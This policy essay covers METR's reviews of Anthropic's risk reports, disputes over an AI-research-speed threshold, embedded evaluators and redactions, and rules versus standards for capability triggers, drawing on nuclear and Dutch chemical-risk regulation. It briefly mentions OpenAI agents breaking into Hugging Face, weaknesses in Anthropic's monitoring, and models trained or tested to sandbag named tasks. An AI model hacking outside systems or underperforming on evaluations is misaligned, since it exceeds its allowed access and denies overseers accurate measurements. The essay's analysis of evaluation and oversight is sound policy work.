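METR published its review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

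That last doubt matters a lot because much of Anthropic's case rests on having looked for severe misalignment and not found it. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the company's tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.6% if the tests would catch severe misalignment 95% of the time, but only to about 5.3% if they would catch it half the time.

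The reviewers agreed that the risk was low largely because of a judgement about capability (the first row of the table), namely that the model lacked certain abilities. The risk may therefore stop being low when a more capable model arrives, even if the safeguards stay the same.

### A threshold claim that came down to 1.97

Under the July wording of Anthropic's policy, a doubled rate of progress meets the threshold for automated AI research if AI plausibly caused the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic's research, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had to estimate its own speed, and its best task-based tests of research ability could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed because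 they had saturated, as ai.rud.is points out.

Anthropic's public answer was that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The confidential version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

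On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR released a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors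 from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Whether such evidence crosses a threshold of two depends on how much certainty the threshold requires. If the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers 95% of the probability, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor exceeds two is roughly 40%. That would trigger an obligation that begins when a developer has "plausibly" doubled its pace, but not one that begins when it has "probably" done so.

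The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Anthropic's wording refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average over a fixed period. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year on average, and by 13 in its best year. If it now rises by 20 points a year, that is double the average rate but only about 1.5 times the best year's. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

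The condition about causes is harder still. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but this estimate was subjective and very uncertain, and METR found no consensus among Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra uses a simple model to explain how this is consistent with a factor of two for the company. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this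 to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic soon moved closer to METR's view. In a filing for its planned share sale in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the redacted public version of the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Why METR disputed the threshold claim more

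The threshold claim was easier to dispute than the risk claim. The estimate of research speed lay almost exactly on the threshold, so a small change in the data or the baseline could reverse the answer. "Low" risk covers a wide range, so METR might have estimated the risk at ten times Anthropic's private figure, if there was one, and still have called it low. These reviews therefore don't show that outsiders can agree about risk but not about capability thresholds.

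The threshold claim was also more specific than the risk claim. Anthropic had committed itself to a factor of two, which METR could compare with the company's own figures. Neither Anthropic nor METR put a number on "low" risk, so METR could criticise the argument for it but had no definite figure to contradict. METR also needed only modest evidence to dispute the threshold claim, because it found a crossing plausible without asserting that one had happened.

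METR agreed only with the conclusion about risk, as it had in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration in research before full automation. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the published evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

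So METR reached the same conclusion about risk as Anthropic, but partly for different reasons. In both May and October, those reasons mostly concerned what the models could not do.

One case can't show which quantity is generally easier to check, especially since it involved one company and one reviewer, and METR had far more information about research speed than about misalignment. The threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, also had more in common with the inputs to a risk model than with a test score, because checking it meant estimating how much a whole company had sped up and why. If Anthropic had instead promised new safeguards for any model that solved 50 of 100 specified research tasks, METR could have asked for the tasks and rerun them. An Ispra-style exercise that covered both a fixed test and a risk estimate would compare the two more fairly.

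### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR has gained more access since its first review, but it has also had to leave out more evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR also read the five passages Anthropic had kept out of the public text and judged the redactions against four criteria.

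| Review | What METR could see | Redactions and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both drafts of the report and other material | METR found the redactions in Anthropic's report justified on balance |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other non-public evidence | METR assessed five redacted passages; it reviewed the original and a revised report |
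| May 2026, automated research | Non-public evidence and answers from Anthropic | METR reviewed the original report and the changes that Anthropic planned |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | The private risk report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
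| 5 November 2026, research speed | Training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff | The same terms; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's right to veto a review can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because they know it might block a harsh review. The October review was harsh anyway. Jurkovic and colleagues called it relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal report. But that report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the published version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

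For the November assessment, Anthropic provided data and access to researchers from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but the redactions removed most of the evidence it had relied on most heavily. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

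Outsiders can therefore check METR's fit to the capabilities index but not its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all.

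The argument for secrecy here is about safety as well as commerce. Evidence about what makes AI research faster could help other developers speed up, which is the danger the threshold is meant to detect. A possible remedy is to show the same evidence to a second evaluator. If both evaluators independently reach the same conclusion, the public has more reason to believe it, though it still can't inspect the data.

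### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, and independence rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate.

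*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at GovAI and other institutions, proposes terms for such arrangements. Evaluators would work continuously in the developer's offices, with the same access as employees who assess risk or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and control its wording. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

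Earlier trials fell well short of that. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

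More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as leaders of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work if companies follow the advice. The signatories want companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unwelcome finding. They would allow redactions only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have justified its November redactions under those terms, because information that helps competitors build models faster is intellectual property.

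Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators use their access to try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early for this, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra wants evaluators to first produce new evidence by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then form their own views on difficult questions of judgement, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying.

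Publishing the evidence would also let competitors copy safety methods that work, bring in scientists with no stake in faster development, and expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company. Cotra concedes that limited staff and the need to protect intellectual property rule out complete openness. The August report gives both sides some support. METR could test the factor-of-two claim because it was precise, as Apollo's approach requires, but "low" was too vague to falsify. The November redactions, six weeks after Cotra's article, showed how little evidence may be left after redaction when the subject is research speed.

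Other critics doubt that METR is the right organisation for the job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI laboratories. A ban on owning shares doesn't address those social ties. METR's reviews are some evidence against bias, since it contradicted Anthropic about the threshold and twice found the company's risk arguments inadequate. A sceptic could reply that it still agreed in May, October and November that the risk was low or very low.

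The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because better reviewers would still depend on access that a company grants voluntarily and can narrow later. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

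Legislators and officials could make access compulsory. Charnock and colleagues write that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The EU's AI Office is seeking expert advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

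## Should a trigger be a precise rule or an open standard?

A subpoena can give officials the evidence, but they still have to decide whether it meets the trigger, and the trigger's wording determines how hard that is. Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers set its content before anyone drives, and a court needs only a speed reading to apply it. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because the court decides afterwards what was reasonable, given conditions such as rain and traffic.

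The speed limit is over-inclusive because it punishes someone who drives at 35 on an empty road at dawn, and under-inclusive because it allows 28 on ice. A sensible court applying the duty to drive reasonably would decide both cases correctly, but drivers would have to guess its verdict, and another court might disagree.

### What precision costs

The economic analysis of this choice goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), which treats precision as a matter of degree. A rule excludes some of the circumstances that a decision-maker would consider under a standard. A speed limit, for example, excludes the weather. In their analysis, lawmakers should add precision until the next addition would cost more than it saves.

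In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver compares three ways to decide when airline pilots must retire. The first bars everyone over 60. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses long tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A transparent rule uses words that everyone understands the same way, an accessible rule is easy to apply, and a congruent rule produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. "Unreasonable risk" is close to what the lawmaker cares about, but people will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but applying them would take a lot of work in each case. An exception for healthy pilots over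 60 would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to define "healthy".

Diver adapts Ehrlich and Posner's list of costs to compare wordings. A lawmaker should ask how many people will comply, how often the wording will give the wrong result, and how much it will cost to write and apply. The answers vary by area of law. Of four American agencies Diver had studied, the one responsible for mine safety had the most cases and the most transparent penalties.

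### Kaplow's comparison

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. Somebody has to work out what the law should require either way, so the choice affects who does that work, when, and how many times.

A rule usually takes more work to write, because lawmakers must do the research in advance, including for situations that may never arise. A standard takes more work to use, because people who want to obey it must predict what an official will later decide, and the official must then investigate and decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires, whereas people who face a vague standard may not bother to get advice.

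Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends heavily on how often it will apply. Millions of people drive every day, so it is worth studying a road once and putting up a sign. If a situation arises once in ten years, the research for a rule may be wasted.

Some invented costs show how this works for an AI trigger. An agency could spend $12 million on a rule that names 100 hacking tasks, a testing procedure and a cut-off. Applying it would then cost the developer and the agency $1 million per model between them. Or the agency could spend $2 million on a standard that covers any model "capable of serious cyberattacks". Each application would cost $3 million, because both sides would hire experts and argue. For *n* models the totals, in millions of dollars, are

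12 + *n* for the rule and 2 + 3*n* for the standard.

The rule and the standard cost the same with five models. With three models, the standard is cheaper ($11 million against $15 million), and with 20, the rule is cheaper ($32 million against $62 million).

The comparison also depends on how long the rule stays useful. Suppose the agency assesses three models a year for four years. The standard costs $38 million. The rule costs $24 million if it stays useful throughout, but $60 million if models master the tasks so quickly that the agency has to write a new test every year.

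Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, two things people often confuse. Lawmakers can write a complex rule, with different speed limits for lorries, rain and darkness, and a court can apply a standard crudely by looking at speed alone. Over-inclusion is mostly a fault of simple rules, because lawmakers who already know which circumstances matter can write them into the rule, as in Diver's tables for pilots. They can't do this for circumstances nobody has thought of yet, so a standard has a real advantage in those cases.

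### A number can be a standard

If a law requires safeguards for any model whose yearly risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000 but doesn't say how to estimate that risk, it is largely a standard under Kaplow's definition, despite its numerical threshold. After the developer has built the model, someone still has to decide which attacks to include, which experts to ask, whether to report the median or the average, and whether to count the risk before or after safeguards. Those decisions can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred, so they largely determine whether the law requires safeguards for a given model.

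A capability threshold may contain no number. "Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds" is a standard, like "reasonable speed", whereas a named test with a fixed procedure and cut-off is a rule.

| | Content fixed in advance | Content settled when someone applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Solves at least 50 of 100 named tasks, with fixed tools, attempts, token budget and grader | "Significantly helps novices to build a biological weapon" |
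| Risk | Exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year in a published calculation with fixed assumptions | Exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year by any reasonable method |

Diver warned against judging a rule's transparency by its words alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", a rule using that phrase would be as transparent as the age limit. Numerical rules can also be less exact than they look. Results under xAI's limit on answers to restricted queries depended on which queries were chosen, and results under Anthropic's threshold of doubled research progress depended on the choice of baseline.

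Diver also suggested measuring these qualities by asking a random sample of a rule's intended audience to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that agree with one another would measure transparency, and the share that agree with the lawmaker's intended answers would measure congruence. The ammonia exercise came close to a test of transparency. Its six teams would have split four to two over whether the frequency of the accident at the ship's unloading arm exceeded a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. Seven of the 15 possible pairs of teams would have reached the same verdict, slightly fewer than the half expected if each team had tossed a coin.

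A fixed test also produces disagreement near its cut-off, as in the invented example of a score of 46, but over a much narrower range. A model that truly solves 65% of such tasks would score below 50 on a 100-task test only about once in 1,000 runs. By contrast, the estimates for the unloading arm differed by a factor of 615, so the teams could have disagreed about whether an accident exceeded the limit even if its true frequency was ten times that limit.

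The number in an open risk limit still restricts what a developer can argue, and Ehrlich and Posner's idea of removing circumstances from consideration helps explain how. The number settles how much risk is acceptable and leaves open only how much risk there is. If the limit is below 1 in 5,000, a developer that publishes an estimate of 1 in 5,000 has admitted exceeding it, whereas a developer that must keep risk "low" can always say that 1 in 5,000 is low.

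Many comparisons of capability and risk triggers therefore confuse the choice of what to measure with the choice between a rule and a standard. Someone who prefers "50 of 100 tasks" to "1 in 10,000" may simply prefer a rule to a standard. Comparing the quantities themselves requires comparing triggers in the same column of the table. A regulator could also fix the assumptions behind a risk estimate, if it were willing to choose them.

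### How the considerations apply to AI

Kaplow's comparison favours a standard when officials would apply a rule too rarely to justify writing it. That depends on the number of decisions, not the number of companies. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, but each releases several models a year, and the chairs of the EU's code of practice expected hundreds of models to pass the compute threshold within a few years.

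The frequency argument also overlooks that when there are few companies, each one can influence what the regulator learns. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, study a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance will cost, using bank capital requirements as their main example. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what banks do, work out their costs, and then set a better requirement. This works well with many small banks, because none of them can influence the result alone. But a single large bank can deliberately hold too little capital to make a strict requirement look too expensive.

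Suppose a safeguard would be worth $100 million to the public, and would cost a developer $40 million to build in during training but $120 million to add after release. An official who decides after release would compare $100 million with $120 million and not require the safeguard. A developer that expects this will skip the safeguard, even though building it in during training would have been worthwhile. A rule announced before training avoids this problem if the regulator enforces it, as Kotowski and colleagues assume. But they also find that greater uncertainty about costs makes a standard more attractive, and the cost of AI safeguards is very uncertain.

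Large companies can influence a rule too, while officials are writing it. Mahoney and Sanchirico point out in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that lawmakers who tailor a rule to one activity usually depend on the regulated parties for information, and that those parties may use that dependence to their own advantage. An agency that needs developers' help to choose 100 hacking tasks could end up with tasks that those developers' models fail.

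The speed of AI progress is a reason not to name a specific test in the trigger. Diver notes that amending a rule is expensive and that the outdated version does harm in the meantime. The retirement age for American airline pilots stayed at 60 from 1959 until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007, and an AI test can become useless within two years. A phrase such as "significant help to novices" lasts longer, but its meaning can change over time. If officials measure help against whatever is already available, models could become very dangerous through a series of small increases, none large enough to meet the standard.

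Differences between models also make a single cut-off inaccurate. Two models might both score 46, but anyone can download the first and remove its safeguards, while the second runs only on its developer's computers behind filters and monitoring. This is a reason for a more complex rule, perhaps with a cut-off of 30 for downloadable models and 50 for the others. It is a reason for a standard only if nobody can list the important differences in advance. For example, a list written for single models in 2024 could easily have left out large teams of agents that share what they learn.

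Diver would expect lawmakers to choose flexible or intricate wording when mistakes are expensive. For AI, however, missing a dangerous model may be far more expensive than burdening a harmless one. Suppose there are 20 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones. Each dangerous model missed costs $1 billion on average, and each harmless one burdened costs $50 million.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened | Total cost |
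|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50 or more | 8 | 1 | $8.05 billion |
| Expert panel applying a standard | 4 | 2 | $4.1 billion |
| Score of 30 or more | 2 | 8 | $2.4 billion |

The cut-off of 30 makes ten mistakes and the panel makes six, but the cut-off costs less because most of its mistakes only burden a harmless model. If each of those mistakes cost $500 million instead, the panel would cost less, at $5 billion against $6 billion. A panel could also decide to be cautious, but it would have to defend that caution in every case against a company with a lot of money at stake.

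A precise cut-off also encourages developers to evade it, for example by making little effort to draw out a model's abilities during testing or by training the model to fail the named tasks. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, observes that schemes to get round simple legal commands can make complexity unavoidable. Lawmakers close one gap after another, and the simple rule grows long. Under a standard, an official could examine a suspiciously low score and conclude that the developer had deliberately kept it down.

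A developer doesn't need such tricks under a standard, though, because it can interpret the wording in its own favour and leave the state to prove otherwise. Diver expects lawmakers to prefer very transparent wording for offences that are easy to hide, such as the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Weak elicitation is also easy to hide. A rule that specifies the tools and number of attempts to use in testing, and the records a developer must keep, would give an auditor specific requirements to check.

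These considerations don't favor either form in general. Diver's comparison of different kinds of legal wording suggests a partial solution, which is to use both forms at different stages. Rules about who has broken the law tend to be precise because everyone has to apply them, while rules about punishment are vaguer because a few officials apply them in fewer cases. Licensing criteria also tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, since they require a prediction about a large and complicated matter. Deciding whether to allow the release of an advanced AI model is much like licensing. On this reasoning, a precise rule should determine which models need a closer look, and a standard should govern the decision about each one. Existing laws have roughly this structure and use compute for the precise rule.

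### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest discussion of this choice for AI. It contrasts principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

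Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' own capacity. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time, but each requirement can have its own level of precision, and some could be rules from the start. They also treat who should fill in the details as a separate question from how precise the details should be. This matters for triggers because California's law leaves each developer to write its own capability thresholds, and a precise threshold would protect the public only if it were also set at a sensible level.

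Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on seven assumptions, and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Two of them are that the risks are poorly understood and changing rapidly, and that many safety practices are still new. Both still look right in late 2026, when company risk reports rely on words such as "unlikely" and METR finds the reports' arguments inadequate. Another assumption is that developers can cope with uncertain regulation. Companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford lawyers, so Kaplow's worry that people won't pay for advice about a vague standard hardly applies to them.

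The assumptions about regulators are more debatable. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. However, a regulator with too little information to write a good test may also have too little to notice when a company is applying a principle badly, especially if developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, as they also assume. METR's reviewers found faults in Anthropic's reasoning without first having to devise a better threshold, which suggests that judging can indeed be easier than writing rules. But they could do so only because Anthropic gave them confidential evidence. Without the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend, a principle leaves the decision to the developer.

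Government testing has also improved since 2024. The British and American institutes can now run hacking evaluations on the leading models with safeguards off, which makes a precise rule about hacking more realistic. Biological weapons are a harder case because the largest laboratory trial and the computer-based study reached very different results on uplift. Policymakers who follow Schuett and colleagues' reasoning could therefore adopt a precise rule for hacking while keeping a standard for biology.

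A standard can also turn into something like a rule as an agency applies it. If the agency decides that a certain model gives novices "significant help" and publishes its reasons, later developers can compare their models with that one. In making each decision, the agency does some of the research that a rule would have required in advance. Developers can only make the comparison if the agency publishes enough detail, which is difficult if the evidence is hazardous or commercially secret.

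### Presumptions, safe harbours and expiry dates

Lawmakers can also combine a precise line with room for judgement. For example, they can use a presumption, which treats something as true unless someone proves otherwise. The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can try to show that it doesn't. A presumption is useful when one side has most of the information, because it gives that side a reason to disclose it.

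A high capability score is usually stronger evidence than a low one, so a regulator could presume that a high-scoring model needs safeguards unless the developer shows that the model had memorised the answers. The regulator should probably not presume that a low-scoring model is safe unless the developer proves that the testers tried hard to get a high score.

A safe harbour is a precise set of conditions that guarantees compliance with a vaguer duty. For example, the law might require people to drive reasonably and guarantee that anyone driving below 20 miles an hour has done so. People outside the safe harbour can still argue that they complied with the duty. The EU's voluntary code of practice has a similar purpose, but many of its provisions require judgement, so it is harder to tell who has met them.

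A safe harbour for low scores would reward the evasion that makes them unreliable. It would be safer to base one on precautions, such as installing a specified set of safeguards. Developers would then not have to prove anything about their models' capabilities, and would gain nothing from sandbagging or weak elicitation. However, they might stop looking for better safeguards once they had installed the listed ones.

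Expiry dates can keep a law from relying on an obsolete test. A law could say that its hacking test lapses after 18 months, or as soon as any model scores above 90%. Developers would gain from delay if no trigger applied until officials agreed on a new test. If every new model instead counted as over the threshold in the meantime, developers would have a strong reason to help write the replacement, though officials would need to make sure developers didn't make it too easy.

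An agency could instead update the test regularly under a procedure fixed by law. The requirement may then change after developers have made expensive decisions about a model, which is the problem Kotowski and colleagues describe. The law could protect developers by applying the test in force when training began, but they would then have the whole training period to prepare their model to fail it. As a compromise, the agency could announce the cut-off, the areas of hacking covered and the elicitation procedure before training, but keep the tasks secret until the test.

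## Could a regulator own the risk model and feed it with checked scores?

An agency that can write a test into law could also write the calculation that turns the result into a risk estimate. Developers would supply a measured score and the agency every other number, so nobody would have to check each company's private forecast. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical sites and banks have each taken over part of a risk calculation from the companies they supervise.

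### The NRC's own plant models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains its own risk models of American reactors, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, alongside the plant operators' own assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Atomic Speedometers*, likens the operators' models to speedometers and the NRC's to radar guns. Coyne (2024), in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, counts 67 SPAR models, enough to cover every operating plant. Each describes particular reactors, but all share the same structure, naming and industry-average failure rates, so an analyst who knows one can work with the others. Where possible, the NRC compares its results with the operator's to see how much the standard assumptions matter.

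NRC staff use the models mainly to rate failings at plants. Suppose an inspector finds that poor maintenance disabled a pump. If the problem passes some screening questions, an analyst calculates how much it raised the yearly frequency of core damage, an accident in which cooling water no longer covers the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) assigns a colour to the increase:

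| Colour | Added frequency of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

With made-up numbers, core damage might have a frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year when the pump works and 8 in 100,000 when it doesn't. If the pump was out of action for three months, the increase averaged over the year is

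0.25 × 0.00006 = 0.000015,

which is yellow. If the operator can show that the pump failed only a month before the inspection, the increase falls to 0.000005, which is white. The operator can argue its case at a public conference or in writing before a panel makes the final decision, and it can appeal afterwards. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

The panel also considers evidence other than the calculation. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) calls a decision "risk-based" if it rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and "risk-informed" if officials weigh those results together with other factors, such as safety margins and layers of protection. The commission endorsed only the second approach. It thought reactor risk assessments too uncertain to decide matters alone, partly because analysts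 may have missed ways an accident could happen. It did accept probabilistic calculations as proof of compliance with certain criteria, such as radiation dose limits. The NRC has no model for some problems, including serious faults in spent fuel pools, so its *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020) sends those faults to a qualitative procedure.

In 2016 the NRC considered giving up its own SPAR models to save money. It soon rejected the option of using the operators' results, because relying on them without independent verification would conflict with its role as an independent regulator. It also considered having its staff run the operators' models, which use at least four different software packages. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) reports that staff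 estimated this would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million for keeping SPAR. The gap would have narrowed by 2025, but the staff never completed the analysis. Operators also worried that their proprietary calculations would not stay secret.

The NRC kept SPAR, but the argument continued. In 2017 one operator asked the agency to use the operator's model whenever the two gave very different results and the operator's was more detailed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendation* (2018) reports that staff expected the question to come up again "inevitably". The inspector general's earlier report attributes most disagreements to the two sides' assumptions about inputs and the situation, rather than to the models themselves. Similarly, in the ammonia exercises, the teams' biggest differences over pipes came from their figures for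 length and hours of use.

The NRC's models are less independent than the radar comparison suggests. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) reports that the SPAR models take their success criteria largely from the industry's own models. A success criterion states what is enough to prevent an accident, such as that one of two pumps must start within 30 minutes. If the industry has the time wrong, the NRC's estimate will probably be wrong too, and comparing the two estimates won't reveal the error. The NRC has run its own simulations to check some of these criteria, and changed some as a result. The NRC also depends on operators to volunteer the information that keeps its models up to date, as Zoulis told them in *PRA Counterpart Meeting* (2021).

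### One program for every Dutch site

The Dutch government went further and told companies which program to use. Dutch law limits a nearby resident's yearly risk of death from a site with hazardous substances to 1 in a million. Consultants used to calculate this risk with whatever software they preferred, and a benchmark study published in 2001 found significant differences between their results. Such differences can decide whether a town may build houses on a piece of land. The government chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008, along with a calculation manual. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues point out that decisions with important consequences for industry, land use and the protection of citizens now depend on this method.

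Two consultants who enter the same facts about a site should now get the same answer. But they can still enter different facts, and any error in the shared program's physics or failure rates is repeated at every site in the country.

The program also became outdated. The National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM), which administers it, reported that version 6.54 did not support Windows 8 or Windows 10 and that users were finding it increasingly hard to install. The successor made over 40 improvements to the underlying models, which changed the calculated risks. RIVM's *Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8* examined 149 situations in advance and found that the new version would put two of them over the limit even though nothing at the site had changed, so a company or local authority would have to act.

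The Dutch still use the scheme, and have used a newer version of it since January 2025. RIVM has published an overview of how this version differs from the previous one. Anyone who proposes a change to the method must justify it according to a protocol in RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*, and a ministry then decides whether to adopt the change.

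Flanders, in neighbouring Belgium, had similar inconsistencies, partly because of different software and partly because of how certified experts interpreted the task. *Road to More Uniform and More Transparent Results for the Qra* recommends shared software from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, along with better quality control and joint training for the experts, since shared software alone would not fix differences in interpretation.

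### Limits on banks' own models

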